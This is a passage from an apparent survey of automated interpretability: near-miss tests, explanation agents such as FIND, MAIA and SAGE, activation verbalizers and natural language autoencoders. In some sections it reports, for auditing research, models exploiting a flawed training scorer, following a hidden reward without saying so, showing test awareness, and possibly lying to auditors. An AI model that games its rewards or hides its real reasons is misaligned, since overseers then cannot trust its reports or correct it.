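Transluce's training uses only the best explanation, while preference training also uses the worse ones. It takes pairs of explanations for the same unit and adjusts the explainer so that the higher-scoring one becomes more probable relative to the other. In the example above, the explainer would learn to prefer the word fragments to the technical terms. Both kinds of training pass on the scorer's faults, so if broad explanations score too well, the explainer will learn to write them.

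### Testing explanations on near misses

Broad explanations score too well when the non-activating texts are random. For example, "the word 'stop'" is too broad for a feature that fires only on "don't stop" and "won't stop", but random texts rarely contain the word. The scorer accepts all 20 activating texts and rejects all 20 random ones, for a balanced accuracy of 1. If the 20 non-activating texts are instead about bus stops and stopping for lunch, the scorer accepts them too, and the balanced accuracy falls to 0.5.

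In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) try to fix explanations that are too broad or that ignore polysemanticity. They search for sentences that closely resemble the activating examples but do not activate the feature. These sentences can disprove an explanation and help the explainer revise it. OpenAI's earlier revision method relied on GPT-4 to generate the right counterexample, whereas a similarity search can find cases that the explainer would not have generated. Ma and colleagues also propose a more structured form of explanation. Agents such as SAGE go further and run their own experiments on a feature.

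In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) make near misses part of their standard for evidence. They rate a label as weakly supported if it rests only on selected activating examples, and as moderately supported if it predicts activations on unseen texts, both activating and non-activating. Stronger support requires counterexamples and tests that distinguish the feature from similar ones. Detection with random non-activating texts therefore provides only moderate support. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and cite earlier work in which many explanations did not distinguish a feature from its closest neighbours.

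## Agents that run experiments to explain a unit

A similarity search for near misses gives the explainer better evidence, but the explainer still can't collect evidence itself. An agent can, because it is a language model that runs code, reads the results and chooses what to run next. It can write its own inputs and record how the unit responds, much as Cammarata's team drew arcs and angles to test a curve detector.

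### The loop

Designs differ, but most agents repeat the same steps:

1. Propose one or more explanations, usually from activating examples.
2. Write inputs on which the explanations predict different activations.
3. Run the inputs through the subject model and record the unit's activations.
4. Keep, revise or drop each explanation.
5. Stop when an explanation holds up or the budget runs out.

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) includes a complete run. GPT-4 received a function that takes a word and returns a number between 0 and 1, and was asked which concept produces high numbers. It had no examples to start from, so it tried everyday words and followed up on the one that returned a high number, "car".

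| Round | Words with a noticeable response | Words below 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | car 0.98 | cat, dog, fish, tree, house |
| 2 | bicycle 0.41 | airplane, love, hate, happiness, sadness |
| 3 | bus 0.98, train 0.13 | boat, walking, running, swimming, lion, television |
| 4 | motorcycle 0.95, scooter 0.54 | helicopter, submarine |

The results for planes and boats ruled out "transport" in general, and GPT-4 concluded that the function responds to ground transportation vehicles, but the correct answer was road transport. A train is a ground vehicle, so its low score of 0.13 was evidence against GPT-4's answer, but GPT-4 didn't follow it up. In the last round it tried motorcycles and submarines, but "ground transport" and "road transport" make the same predictions for both. "Locomotive" or "tram" would have been a better test. GPT-4 also never tried "highway" or "driver", so it had no evidence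 that the function responds only to vehicles.

### Functions with known descriptions

Like OpenAI's neuron puzzles, the functions in FIND have known correct descriptions. Schwettmann and colleagues built over 2,000 of them:

- 1,000 functions take numbers. Most are simple, such as a straight line or a sine wave, but some have added noise or behave differently over part of their range.
- 1,000 functions change strings of letters, for example by reversing them. Of these, 70 percent combine several changes.
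- 200 functions respond to concepts. There are 140 with one concept and 60 with two, which imitate polysemantic neurons.
- Other functions look up facts, such as a country's capital. Some have exceptions, such as returning "undefined" for every country in Asia.

The language model Vicuna-13B implements the concept and fact functions. For a concept, Vicuna is instructed to answer 1 if a word is related to it and 0 if not, and the function returns the probability of 1 divided by the combined probability of 1 and 0. Words that people had listed for a concept averaged 0.85, and words listed for other concepts averaged 0.08. The known description of each function is the instruction given to Vicuna, which Vicuna follows well but not perfectly.

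For numbers and strings, the agent writes code intended to reproduce the function. A numeric answer passes if its squared error, divided by the average square of the true values, is below 0.1. A string answer must exactly match the true output on the test inputs.

A scorer grades a verbal description by using it to pick which of three examples belongs to the function. It does this ten times per function, and guessing would score about 0.33. Schwettmann and colleagues found that this test separates "transportation" from "road transportation" better than asking a model to grade the wording. But the wrong examples come from randomly chosen functions, so an overly broad description like "ground transport" would lose marks only if a wrong example happened to involve something like a train. Detection scoring has the same weakness when it uses random texts.

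#### Agents against passive methods

The team compared the agent with a passive explainer that could not run tests. The passive explainer received ten examples from human-written lists, two related to the function and eight unrelated. In a third condition, the agent started with these examples and then ran its own tests.

| Model and type of function | Agent without examples | Passive explainer | Agent with examples |
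|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, concepts | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4, facts | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5, concepts | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3.5, facts | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The paper's introduction reports that agents outperform passive methods, but the unaided agent did much worse than the passive explainer on concepts. Agents tend to begin with words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which give no information about a function for arachnids or *The New York Times*. The passive explainer had two relevant words from the start. When GPT-4 had the same examples, running experiments did not improve its score on concepts but raised its score on facts from 0.74 to 0.92. The experiments may have helped partly by finding the exceptions, which ten examples can easily miss.

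Even the best agent failed to describe 48 percent of the functions adequately. It usually captured a function's overall behaviour but missed local detail. For example, one numeric function stays near 9.7, drops steeply around x = 5.7, and then stays near 0.7. GPT-4 found both levels and tested every whole number from −50 to 50. The outputs at 5, 6 and 7 were 8.05, 3.81 and 1.23, but GPT-4 placed the drop between −6 and 0.

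The string scores show the same gap, with GPT-4's descriptions in words scoring 0.82 while its code reproduced only 23 percent of the functions. A loose description can often identify the right example out of three. Llama-2, an older open model, often made up a function's outputs without running it.

### Experiments on image models

MAIA, the agent that Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, built for image models, begins with better evidence. It uses GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, and writes short Python programs that call a set of tools:

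- One tool finds the 15 photographs that most activate the neuron.
- An image generator draws pictures from a text prompt.
- An image editor changes part of a picture, for example by adding antelope horns to a horse.
- A fresh copy of GPT-4V describes images without seeing the earlier experiments.
- A log stores results for later rounds.

After each program runs, MAIA receives the neuron's activations and copies of the images with the most active regions marked. If the photographs that most activate a neuron show pets in bow ties, those photographs alone don't show whether it responds to bow ties in general or only to pets in bow ties. MAIA can test this by generating images of a child in a bow tie and a pet without one.

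#### Predicting activations from MAIA's labels

The team took 100 neurons from each of three image models and compared MAIA's labels with those of MILAN, which writes a label from a neuron's top images. Human experts labelled a quarter of the neurons using MAIA's tools. For each label, a language model wrote seven prompts for pictures that should activate the neuron and seven for unrelated pictures. The team pooled the prompts from the MAIA, MILAN and human labels. Another model then chose the seven prompts in the pool that best fitted each label and the seven that fitted it least, and an image generator made a picture from each.

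Pooling the prompts helps expose incomplete labels. Suppose a neuron responds to trains and dogs, but one label mentions only trains. If another label mentions dogs, the first label's "unrelated" pictures may include a dog picture that produces a high activation. The test won't detect the neuron's response to dogs if no label mentions them.

MAIA's labels predicted activations better than MILAN's in all three models and were often about as good as the experts'. The team also built 85 artificial neurons with known descriptions, including some that respond to one thing only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges preferred MAIA's label to MILAN's 73 percent of the time and to an expert's 53 percent. They preferred the experts' labels to MILAN's 83 percent of the time, although the experts labelled only a quarter of the neurons.

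#### Separating the experiments from the stronger model

GPT-4V is much more capable than the captioner in MILAN, so some of MAIA's advantage may come from GPT-4V rather than from the experiments. The team therefore tested MAIA without its image generator, and then without the tool that finds activating photographs. Both versions did worse. A better image generator, DALL-E 3, improved the results.

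An experiment with dog breeds compares the two approaches more directly. The researchers trained a classifier on pictures of four breeds, each of which tended to appear against a particular background. If most of the corgis are on beaches, a corgi neuron and a beach neuron respond most strongly to similar images. An agent can tell them apart by testing them on a generated image of a corgi in snow.

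MAIA examined 50 informative neurons and kept the 22 that seemed to track a breed regardless of the background. The researchers retrained the classifier's final layer on those neurons and tested it on images with the backgrounds switched.

| How the researchers chose the neurons | Neurons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 512 | 0.73 |
| The 50 informative neurons | 50 | 0.78 |
| MILAN's labels | 23 | 0.79 |
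| GPT-4V reading top images | 23 | 0.69 |
| MAIA | 22 | 0.84 |

GPT-4V did badly when it only looked at the top images and well when it could run experiments. This is the study's best evidence that the experiments themselves help, though it comes from one classifier and one artificial dataset. Rott Shaham and colleagues also used MAIA to look for biases in a whole classifier.

In 2024, freely available models did much worse than GPT-4V when used to run MAIA. Later projects have adapted the design to other models. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) can use Claude 3.5 Sonnet and lets the agent reuse variables from earlier experiments. *AnyBottle* (2026) shortens MAIA's instructions for models that run on a researcher's own hardware and recommends one to three prompts or edits at a time.

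### Experiments on language-model features

Experiments on text are simpler because the subject model reads exactly the sentence the agent wrote, with no image generator in between. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) runs such experiments on sparse autoencoder features. GPT-5 reads a feature's ten strongest examples and proposes four explanations, at least one of which should concern what does not activate the feature. It writes a test sentence for each explanation and checks the activation. It can then accept, reject or refine the explanation, or keep it and write another test to find out why the prediction failed. A polysemantic feature can end up with several accepted explanations.

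One feature in the language model Qwen3-4b had the explanation "English negative contractions using 'n't'". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", but neither activated the feature, which responds to "can't". Another feature, in Gemma-2-2b, had an explanation about the locks that programs use to coordinate parallel tasks. SAGE confirmed that it responds to such locks in several programming languages but not to "He turned the lock on the door".

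Han and colleagues compared SAGE with one-shot explanations produced by Neuronpedia's method, also using GPT-5. They tested ten features in each of four layers of three models. For generative accuracy, a language model writes sentences from the explanation, and the score is the share that activate the feature to at least half of its highest activation in the initial examples. Predictive accuracy is essentially the simulation score on new texts. Averaged over the four layers, the results were:

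| Subject model | Generative accuracy, one-shot | Generative accuracy, SAGE | Predictive accuracy, one-shot | Predictive accuracy, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4b | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

SAGE improves generative accuracy by a large margin, but the test is almost the same as SAGE's own loop, which writes sentences from an explanation and checks whether they activate the feature. Generative accuracy, like CoSy, also favours narrow explanations, so "can't" could get a perfect score for a feature that responds to every contraction. That explanation would get a lower predictive accuracy if the test texts included other contractions. SAGE improved predictive accuracy much less, and not at all in one layer of Qwen3-4b.

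In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) use an agent that looks for more evidence against each explanation. The agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar texts that should not. It ranks the explanations on seven measures and revises the best ones up to four times. A revised explanation ranked first for 64 percent of features with GPT-4o mini, 79 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 percent with Claude 4 Sonnet.

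These percentages are less impressive than they look, because a random ranking of four revisions and one original would put a revision first 80 percent of the time. If every feature had four revisions, GPT-4o mini's original explanations ranked first more often than they would by chance.

Individual cases are more convincing. The original explanation of one feature described expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting, and all four revisions added that the text was in informal French. For another feature, explanations about code and about medical research scored almost equally well, so the agent marked the feature as polysemantic instead of choosing between them.

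### Stronger models and remembered answers

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested whether choosing experiments helps a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1. Their agent explained attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and layers of neurons, all from circuits that researchers had already described. GPT-5 judged which published description each of the agent's explanations matched. For comparison, Claude also wrote explanations in one step from a fixed set of experimental results.

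Across six tasks, the agent did about as well as the one-step method. This is consistent with the gains in the dog-breed study and SAGE, because the one-shot explainers there saw only activating examples, while Haklay's one-step method received the results of interventions on the model. Having experimental results may matter more than choosing the experiments, at least for circuits that researchers already understand.

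Some of Claude's answers may also have come from its training data rather than its experiments. One task uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the subject model should complete with "Mary". When asked about the circuit for this task without being given any data, Claude listed the heads by layer and number and described what each one does. During the experiments it never mentioned recognising the task, and its explanations mostly didn't use the published terms. For another task, it could guess a plausible mechanism without any experiments.

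To find out how much the answers depended on the evidence, the team mixed the experimental results with shuffled copies of themselves:

mixed result = (1 − α) × true result + α × shuffled result

Claude's accuracy changed little at lower values of α but fell substantially once α passed 0.7. Raising α would have made no difference if Claude had relied only on memory, so it was using the evidence. Accuracy may have held steady at lower values because Claude filled the gaps from memory, or because the true pattern was still visible through the noise.

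Matching a published description is also an imperfect test because the description can be wrong. According to its published label, one head attends to the previous token, but in 150 ordinary texts it attended most to that token only 42 percent of the time. An agent that rejected this label would have lost marks.

An agent that correctly explains an obscure feature is less likely to be recalling the answer from its training data than one that correctly explains a famous circuit. FIND's functions have been public since 2023, so newer models may have been trained on them, but researchers can generate new functions with the same code.

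### Where the loop goes wrong

Rott Shaham and colleagues report that MAIA still needs human supervision because it is prone to confirmation bias and draws conclusions from small samples. An agent testing whether a neuron detects cars may try taxis, vans and sedans. If the neuron detects all vehicles, every test succeeds even though the explanation is too narrow. SAGE carries this risk because it accepts an explanation after strong activations, although its instructions also include negative controls. MAIA can use a fresh copy of GPT-4V to describe images without giving it the current explanation, but that copy does not choose the next test.

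A faulty tool can also mislead an agent that chose a good test. MAIA's image editor sometimes left an object in place when asked to remove it. If the editor fails to remove a bow tie and the neuron still fires, the agent may wrongly conclude that the neuron doesn't need a bow tie to fire. The team reduced these errors by telling MAIA to request replacements instead of removals, such as a plain shirt in place of the bow tie.

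Stopping rules can also end an investigation before the agent finds an error in its explanation. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent can stop when its leading explanation no longer changes and no new counterexamples appear, which may only mean that it has failed to generate a useful test. SAGE must stop after three reviews, and *AnyBottle* instructs its agent to conclude after 25 rounds. If an explanation is wrong for 5 percent of the inputs it covers, twelve random tests would all miss the error with probability 0.95¹², or about 54 percent. That probability can be much lower if the tests are well chosen, or higher if they are biased.

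Running more tests uses more tokens. SAGE uses about 26,500 tokens per turn, 11 times the length of OpenAI's original explanation prompt. A single turn for each of the 5.5 million Gemma features that EleutherAI's pipeline covered would take about 146 billion tokens, and most features need several turns. Haklay and colleagues' agent averaged 14.2 tool calls per component. For now, agents are more practical for checking selected units than for labelling a whole network.

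Two runs on the same unit can end differently, even with a generous budget. Haklay and colleagues found large differences between runs when Claude grouped heads by function. They proposed checking groupings without a published answer by swapping the weights of two heads and measuring how much the subject model's output changes. Heads with the same function should be nearly interchangeable, so a grouping scores higher when swaps within a group change the output less than swaps between groups. On the Mary and John task, the researchers' own grouping scored 0.21, random groupings averaged −0.28, and the agent's groupings averaged 0.03, with a best run of 0.12. The check can help a researcher choose between runs, but it works only for parts that can be swapped.

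Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, compare three explainers' accounts of a feature and look for agreement, since different explainers often contradict one another. They point out that agents still leave the final verdict to a language model, whose errors may go unnoticed. Explainers can also agree because they share a bias, so DECODE adds several scores and has people inspect the features that are most useful to check.

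## Turning internal states into text

Agents, like the cheaper pipelines, explain one unit at a time. To find out what a language model represents at one point in a conversation, a reader would have to look up every feature active there and combine the labels. Other methods take the model's internal state at a single token, which is the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next, and have a language model describe it. The description applies to that token in that text and may not hold elsewhere.

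### Inserting a state into a prompt

Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, need no extra training when a model reads its own states. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, describe the procedure:

1. Run a text through the subject model and copy the internal state at one token, usually the last.
2. Give the explainer a second prompt, such as "The name of the city is", and insert the copied state into one of its layers.
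3. Let the explainer continue the prompt in words.

Suppose the first text mentions the Louvre and the explainer continues with "Paris". The copied state may have contained the city, or it may have contained only the museum and the explainer added the city from its own training. Every method in this family has this ambiguity.

Li and colleagues tested Patchscopes on six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency. The method found 38 percent of the answers in Llama 3.1 8B and 27 percent in Ministral 8B. Even these scores are generous, because the test inserted each state into every layer in turn and counted an answer as found if any output contained it.

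### Training a model to answer questions about states

LatentQA, by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, fine-tunes the explainer to answer questions about internal states. Training requires questions with known answers, so researchers use conversations in which an instruction determines what the subject model will do. In one example, a user asks for a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. The training question is how the assistant engages the user, and the correct answer mentions paradoxes.

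With this training, the explainer found 64 percent of the facts in Llama. It also received the states of every token in the text, while Patchscopes received the state of only one, so training may not account for the whole gain.

Karvonen and colleagues call such question-answering models activation oracles. They found that an oracle answers better if it first learns the simpler task of reconstructing the surrounding text from an internal state. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) develops oracles that read several layers at once.

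Oracles can be unreliable. Researchers at Anthropic trained their own and found that rewording a question raised or lowered scores by about 10 percent. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. A question can also suggest its answer. If a researcher asks whether the model represents the user as Russian, the oracle can answer "yes" without any evidence from the state.

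### Natural Language Autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that removed the need for questions and known answers. Anthropic developed the method and uses it to audit its Claude models. It trains two language models together. The first, the verbalizer, turns an internal state into a few short paragraphs of English. The second, the reconstructor, is trained to rebuild the state from those paragraphs alone. Both start as copies of the subject model, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study.

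Training has two stages. The first is a warm start:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text that break off at a random point. For each one, it lists the four or five features a language model would most likely use to predict what comes next.
2. The verbalizer learns to write this list from the subject model's state at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the state from the list.

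The second stage uses new text and no lists from Claude:

1. The verbalizer writes descriptions of each state.
2. The reconstructor rebuilds the state from each description, and the squared distance between the true state h and the rebuilt state ĥ is the error.
3. Reinforcement learning makes low-error descriptions more likely, while the reconstructor learns to rebuild states more accurately from the same descriptions.

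The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average state. If always guessing h̄ gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The warm start alone reached an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and full training reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The error can be low even if the text is false or unreadable. In early runs without a warm start, some verbalizers produced garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The warm start and a penalty that limits the verbalizer's drift keep the text in English.

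#### Testing the descriptions

The descriptions could still have contained a private code between the two models, hidden in ordinary English. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor was mostly using the ordinary meaning of the words.

They also edited descriptions to test whether this changed the subject model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description of its state at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese", rebuilt a state from each version of the description, and added the difference between the two to the model's real state. When they scaled this difference up enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme and most often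 ended on "mouse" or "house". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the completions were odd.

Because the edited description contained "mouse", the push may simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 was asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, and a random push of the same kind had less effect. The edit contains no number, so this result is better evidence that the description captured something the model used.

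Descriptions can also suggest causes of a model's behavior that researchers then confirm by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, so researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer. They later found such examples in the data.

#### Invented content

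Many statements in the descriptions are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check statements about the input text, which can be compared with the text itself. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* quotes accuracy figures of 64 percent for statements about themes, 28 percent for named entities and 24 percent for details. For example, the verbalizer's description of a passage on Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

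The team recommends reading descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to statements that recur at neighbouring tokens, because these were more often true. Deleting a true statement also hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging individual statements. None of these checks covers statements about what the model intends or believes, the statements auditors care about most.

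Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false statements in the output of an autoencoder for Qwen3-8B by having a judge reward true statements and penalise false ones. They used this reward only briefly at the end of training, because using it throughout made the text vague. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, changed the reconstruction task. Their reconstructor models the whole range of states that would fit a description instead of making a single best guess, and they report that this slows the growth of invented content.

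#### Rebuilding a state without describing it

A more basic objection is that a false description can still identify a state. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "sailing" for every text about chess and "chess" for every text about sailing. The reconstructor could learn the swap and rebuild both states perfectly. Translating the descriptions into French would not expose the problem, because the French words would be swapped too. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues more generally that reconstruction tests whether the text contains enough information to rebuild the state, and that a false sentence can pass this test.

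*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment with two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, one warmed up on Claude's ordinary guesses and the other on guesses that Claude had deliberately made false.

| Warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Accurate statements after warm start | Accurate statements at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
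| False guesses | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder rebuilt states almost as well as the first, even though nearly everything it wrote was false. Its false guesses usually quoted the snippet's last word correctly, which may have been enough to rebuild the states. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each guess, which describes the last token, reached 0.67.

Training removed some kinds of error. When Claude added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every guess, the verbalizer dropped it within 100 steps, since a constant sentence carries no information about the state. The reward does little to remove false statements that vary with the text, because they do carry information.

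These autoencoders were small, and even the ordinary one was far less accurate than Anthropic's. The share of false statements stayed roughly flat during Anthropic's training, so the fall from 21 to 7.6 percent may not occur in larger models. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE, 0.61, but much more accurate text, so the FVE is a poor guide to accuracy. Chalnev independently invented a similar method and found that its descriptions identified the right state among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) quotes his view that this mostly confirms "that the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good".

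#### Cost

The reinforcement learning stage for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every state, so describing each token of a 10,000-token transcript takes 5 million tokens of output. Bazzani and Mossing made fewer calls to the verbalizer by averaging the states over a stretch of text. Averaging helped reveal passages where Qwen had made up a result, because the signs of invention were spread over the whole passage. But it made a secret word harder to find, because the word showed up mainly at the start of the model's reply.

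### Explaining a feature from its direction

The same technique can explain a single feature. SAEVerbalizer, by Meng and colleagues, inserts a feature's decoder direction into a prompt that ends "The target concept is:", and the model completes the sentence. The team scales the direction to a fixed fraction of the length of the prompt's own states, so that long and short directions have the same influence. They fine-tune only the layers after the insertion point.

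The training explanations come from Neuronpedia. In a random sample of 200 features, only 11.5 percent had both a coherent set of activating examples and an accurate explanation, so a language model filtered the explanations for training and testing.

The main score, Reference Agreement, is the share of new features for which a judge model considers the verbalizer's explanation compatible with Neuronpedia's. These are the results for one layer of Gemma-3-27B:

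| Explanations used in training | Agreement, features from the whole dictionary | Agreement, clear features from its start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| 1,500 | 36.4% | 74.0% |
| 12,000 | 48.1% | 80.5% |
| 48,000 | 52.3% | 80.5% |

The judge accepts explanations that are broader or narrower than the reference, but it does not accept everything, since the untrained model scored under 3 percent. Agreement fell to about 25 percent in a late layer, perhaps because fewer layers remained to turn the direction into words. Every test feature had passed the filter, so the scores don't show how the method handles the many features with no clear pattern.

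Reference Agreement also cannot show whether SAEVerbalizer's explanations are better than those written from activating examples, because it uses the latter as the correct answers. In a few cases the verbalizer's version looks better. For one feature, Neuronpedia's explanation is "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the verbalizer's is "forever", the word on which the feature consistently peaks.

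SAEVerbalizer may take less work per feature than EleutherAI's pipeline, which has to find activating examples for each feature and show them to the explainer. SAEVerbalizer processes one short prompt and generates at most 15 tokens. But someone must first produce and filter thousands of example-based explanations and fine-tune a large model, so the method saves work overall only if researchers reuse the trained verbalizer. Reuse seems feasible, since the verbalizer reached 64 percent agreement on a second dictionary for the same layer without further training.

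### Asking the model why it answered

Asking the subject model for its reasons would take much less work. But a model can give a plausible reason that had no effect on its answer, so researchers test whether the reason predicts what the model does when the input changes. If a model says it rejected a restaurant because it is "too expensive", lowering the price in the prompt should change the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues call this property counterfactual simulatability.

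Another test changes an input that influences the answer and checks whether the model's stated reasoning mentions that input. Opus 4.6 failed this test in the odd-number experiment. It always gave an odd number without the reward formula and almost always an even one with it, yet it never mentioned the reward. The behaviour was fragile, however, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

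Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made a broader comparison using evaluation awareness, meaning signs that a model represents its situation as a test. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if the description of any token mentioned a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, this method flagged more than 5 percent of responses. In seven of those ten, no response openly mentioned a test. Because one description is enough to flag a response, false alarms are likely. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, and the errors were independent, about 5 percent of responses would be flagged by mistake. Among ordinary coding sessions, the team found two that were flagged, or 4 percent, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

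The descriptions also missed things that the model wrote openly. In a scenario that tests whether a model will resort to blackmail, remarks about being tested appeared more often in the model's writing than in the descriptions. Even descriptions of tokens right next to those remarks didn't mention testing.

An auditor could ask the model afterwards whether it had been in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that the question lets the model reread the whole conversation and draw new conclusions, and that a deceptive model might lie. To compare asking a model with verbalizing its internal states directly, Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B identify a blogger's age group, a book's historical period or a writer's native language, using either the text or several descriptions of its own states. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the request.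 But Claude Opus 4.8 read the text and did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either source, so an auditor with a stronger model may not need the descriptions for this purpose.

Descriptions of states are also weak evidence about what causes a model's behavior. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct option, followed by one with the square beside a wrong option. When Qwen answered the last question wrongly, they removed the square to see whether its answer changed. A judge then tried to predict whether it had changed from a description of the state at the square. The judge's accuracy rose during the first 100 training steps, but it did not rise further with 400 more steps or with any of the team's improvements.

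*Would this change your answer?* (2026) edited parts of prompts to test claims that those parts drive a model's behaviour. Three tools that read internal states, including Natural Language Autoencoders, did not help a model predict the effects of these edits better than it could from the transcript alone. When an edit changed the behaviour, the causal link appeared in the autoencoder's text for only 0.6 percent of claims. The same kinds of tools did help identify what researchers had trained into a model, so they seem better at revealing what a model represents than what would change its answer.

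### Whose knowledge the text contains

An explainer model can produce fluent text from the subject model's internal state, the original input or its own knowledge. Li and colleagues used several controls to separate these sources.

The simplest baseline is to give the explainer the input text and the question, with no internal states. On the six kinds of fact, Llama answered 64 percent correctly this way, the same as the explainer trained on LatentQA. A high score on that test is therefore weak evidence about the subject model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model with the full input would probably also do well on all five tasks they used to track their autoencoders.

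A second control tests whether the states simply preserve the input text. Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct that text from the states, then had an ordinary copy of Llama answer from the reconstruction. This copy also averaged 64 percent. The explainer could therefore have succeeded by recovering the question's subject from the states and getting the rest from facts stored in its own weights.

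The most informative control gives the two models different knowledge. The team fine-tuned a subject model on biographies of made-up people, then asked an explainer that had never seen the biographies about six attributes, such as country and favourite food. The team used attributes that matched what a person's name would suggest in one version, shuffled the attributes in a second, and invented both the names and the attributes in a third.

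| Biographies | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the name | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Attributes shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Everything invented | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The explainers did best when they could guess from the name and failed completely when they could not, even though the subject model had learned the invented facts. The team then reversed the test, teaching invented facts to the explainer and using a subject model that had never seen them. The explainer trained on LatentQA averaged 0.27, about the same as the 0.24 it scored when both models knew the facts. Guessing contributed to both scores, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. A simple linear classifier reading the states directly did no better, so the states may have held little information about the facts. Even so, the explainer reported facts that the subject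 model could not have known.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) controls the content of each state more tightly by filling fixed story and marketplace templates with chosen details. Researchers therefore know what each state can contain and can check every claim against it. Shuffling the descriptions so that each state gets the text for another can also reveal text too generic to describe any particular state.

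These controls matter for an Anthropic audit that tested agents on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. Some of the model's training documents described a fictitious Oxford study of those flaws. Agents with a Natural Language Autoencoder found the cause of this behavior without access to the training data, and the autoencoder's descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study.

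The autoencoder's training text never mentioned the study, but its verbalizer began as a copy of the altered Haiku, which had already learned about it. An autoencoder trained on a later layer started from the same copy, but its text did not mention the scoring system, which suggests that the state had some influence on the text. But the state may only have prompted the verbalizer to repeat what it had learned about the study. Starting the verbalizer from an ordinary copy of Haiku 3.5 would help to test this.

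## Automating the explanation of a single decision

When a model gives reasons for its answer, or a verbalizer describes one of its states, the text can be wrong about what caused the answer. Heat maps and circuits are based on the calculation that produced the output, but they are slow to read. Researchers have automated the search for circuits. They have also automated the sorting of heat maps, so that a person reads a few groups instead of thousands of maps.

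### Sorting heat maps into groups

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy. Its heat maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which takes the model's output and divides it backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. Each neuron divides its share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

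Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ ÷ Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is neuron j's share of the output and zᵢⱼ is the contribution of input i to that neuron. If a neuron's share is 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. SpRAy then works as follows:

1. Compute a heat map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
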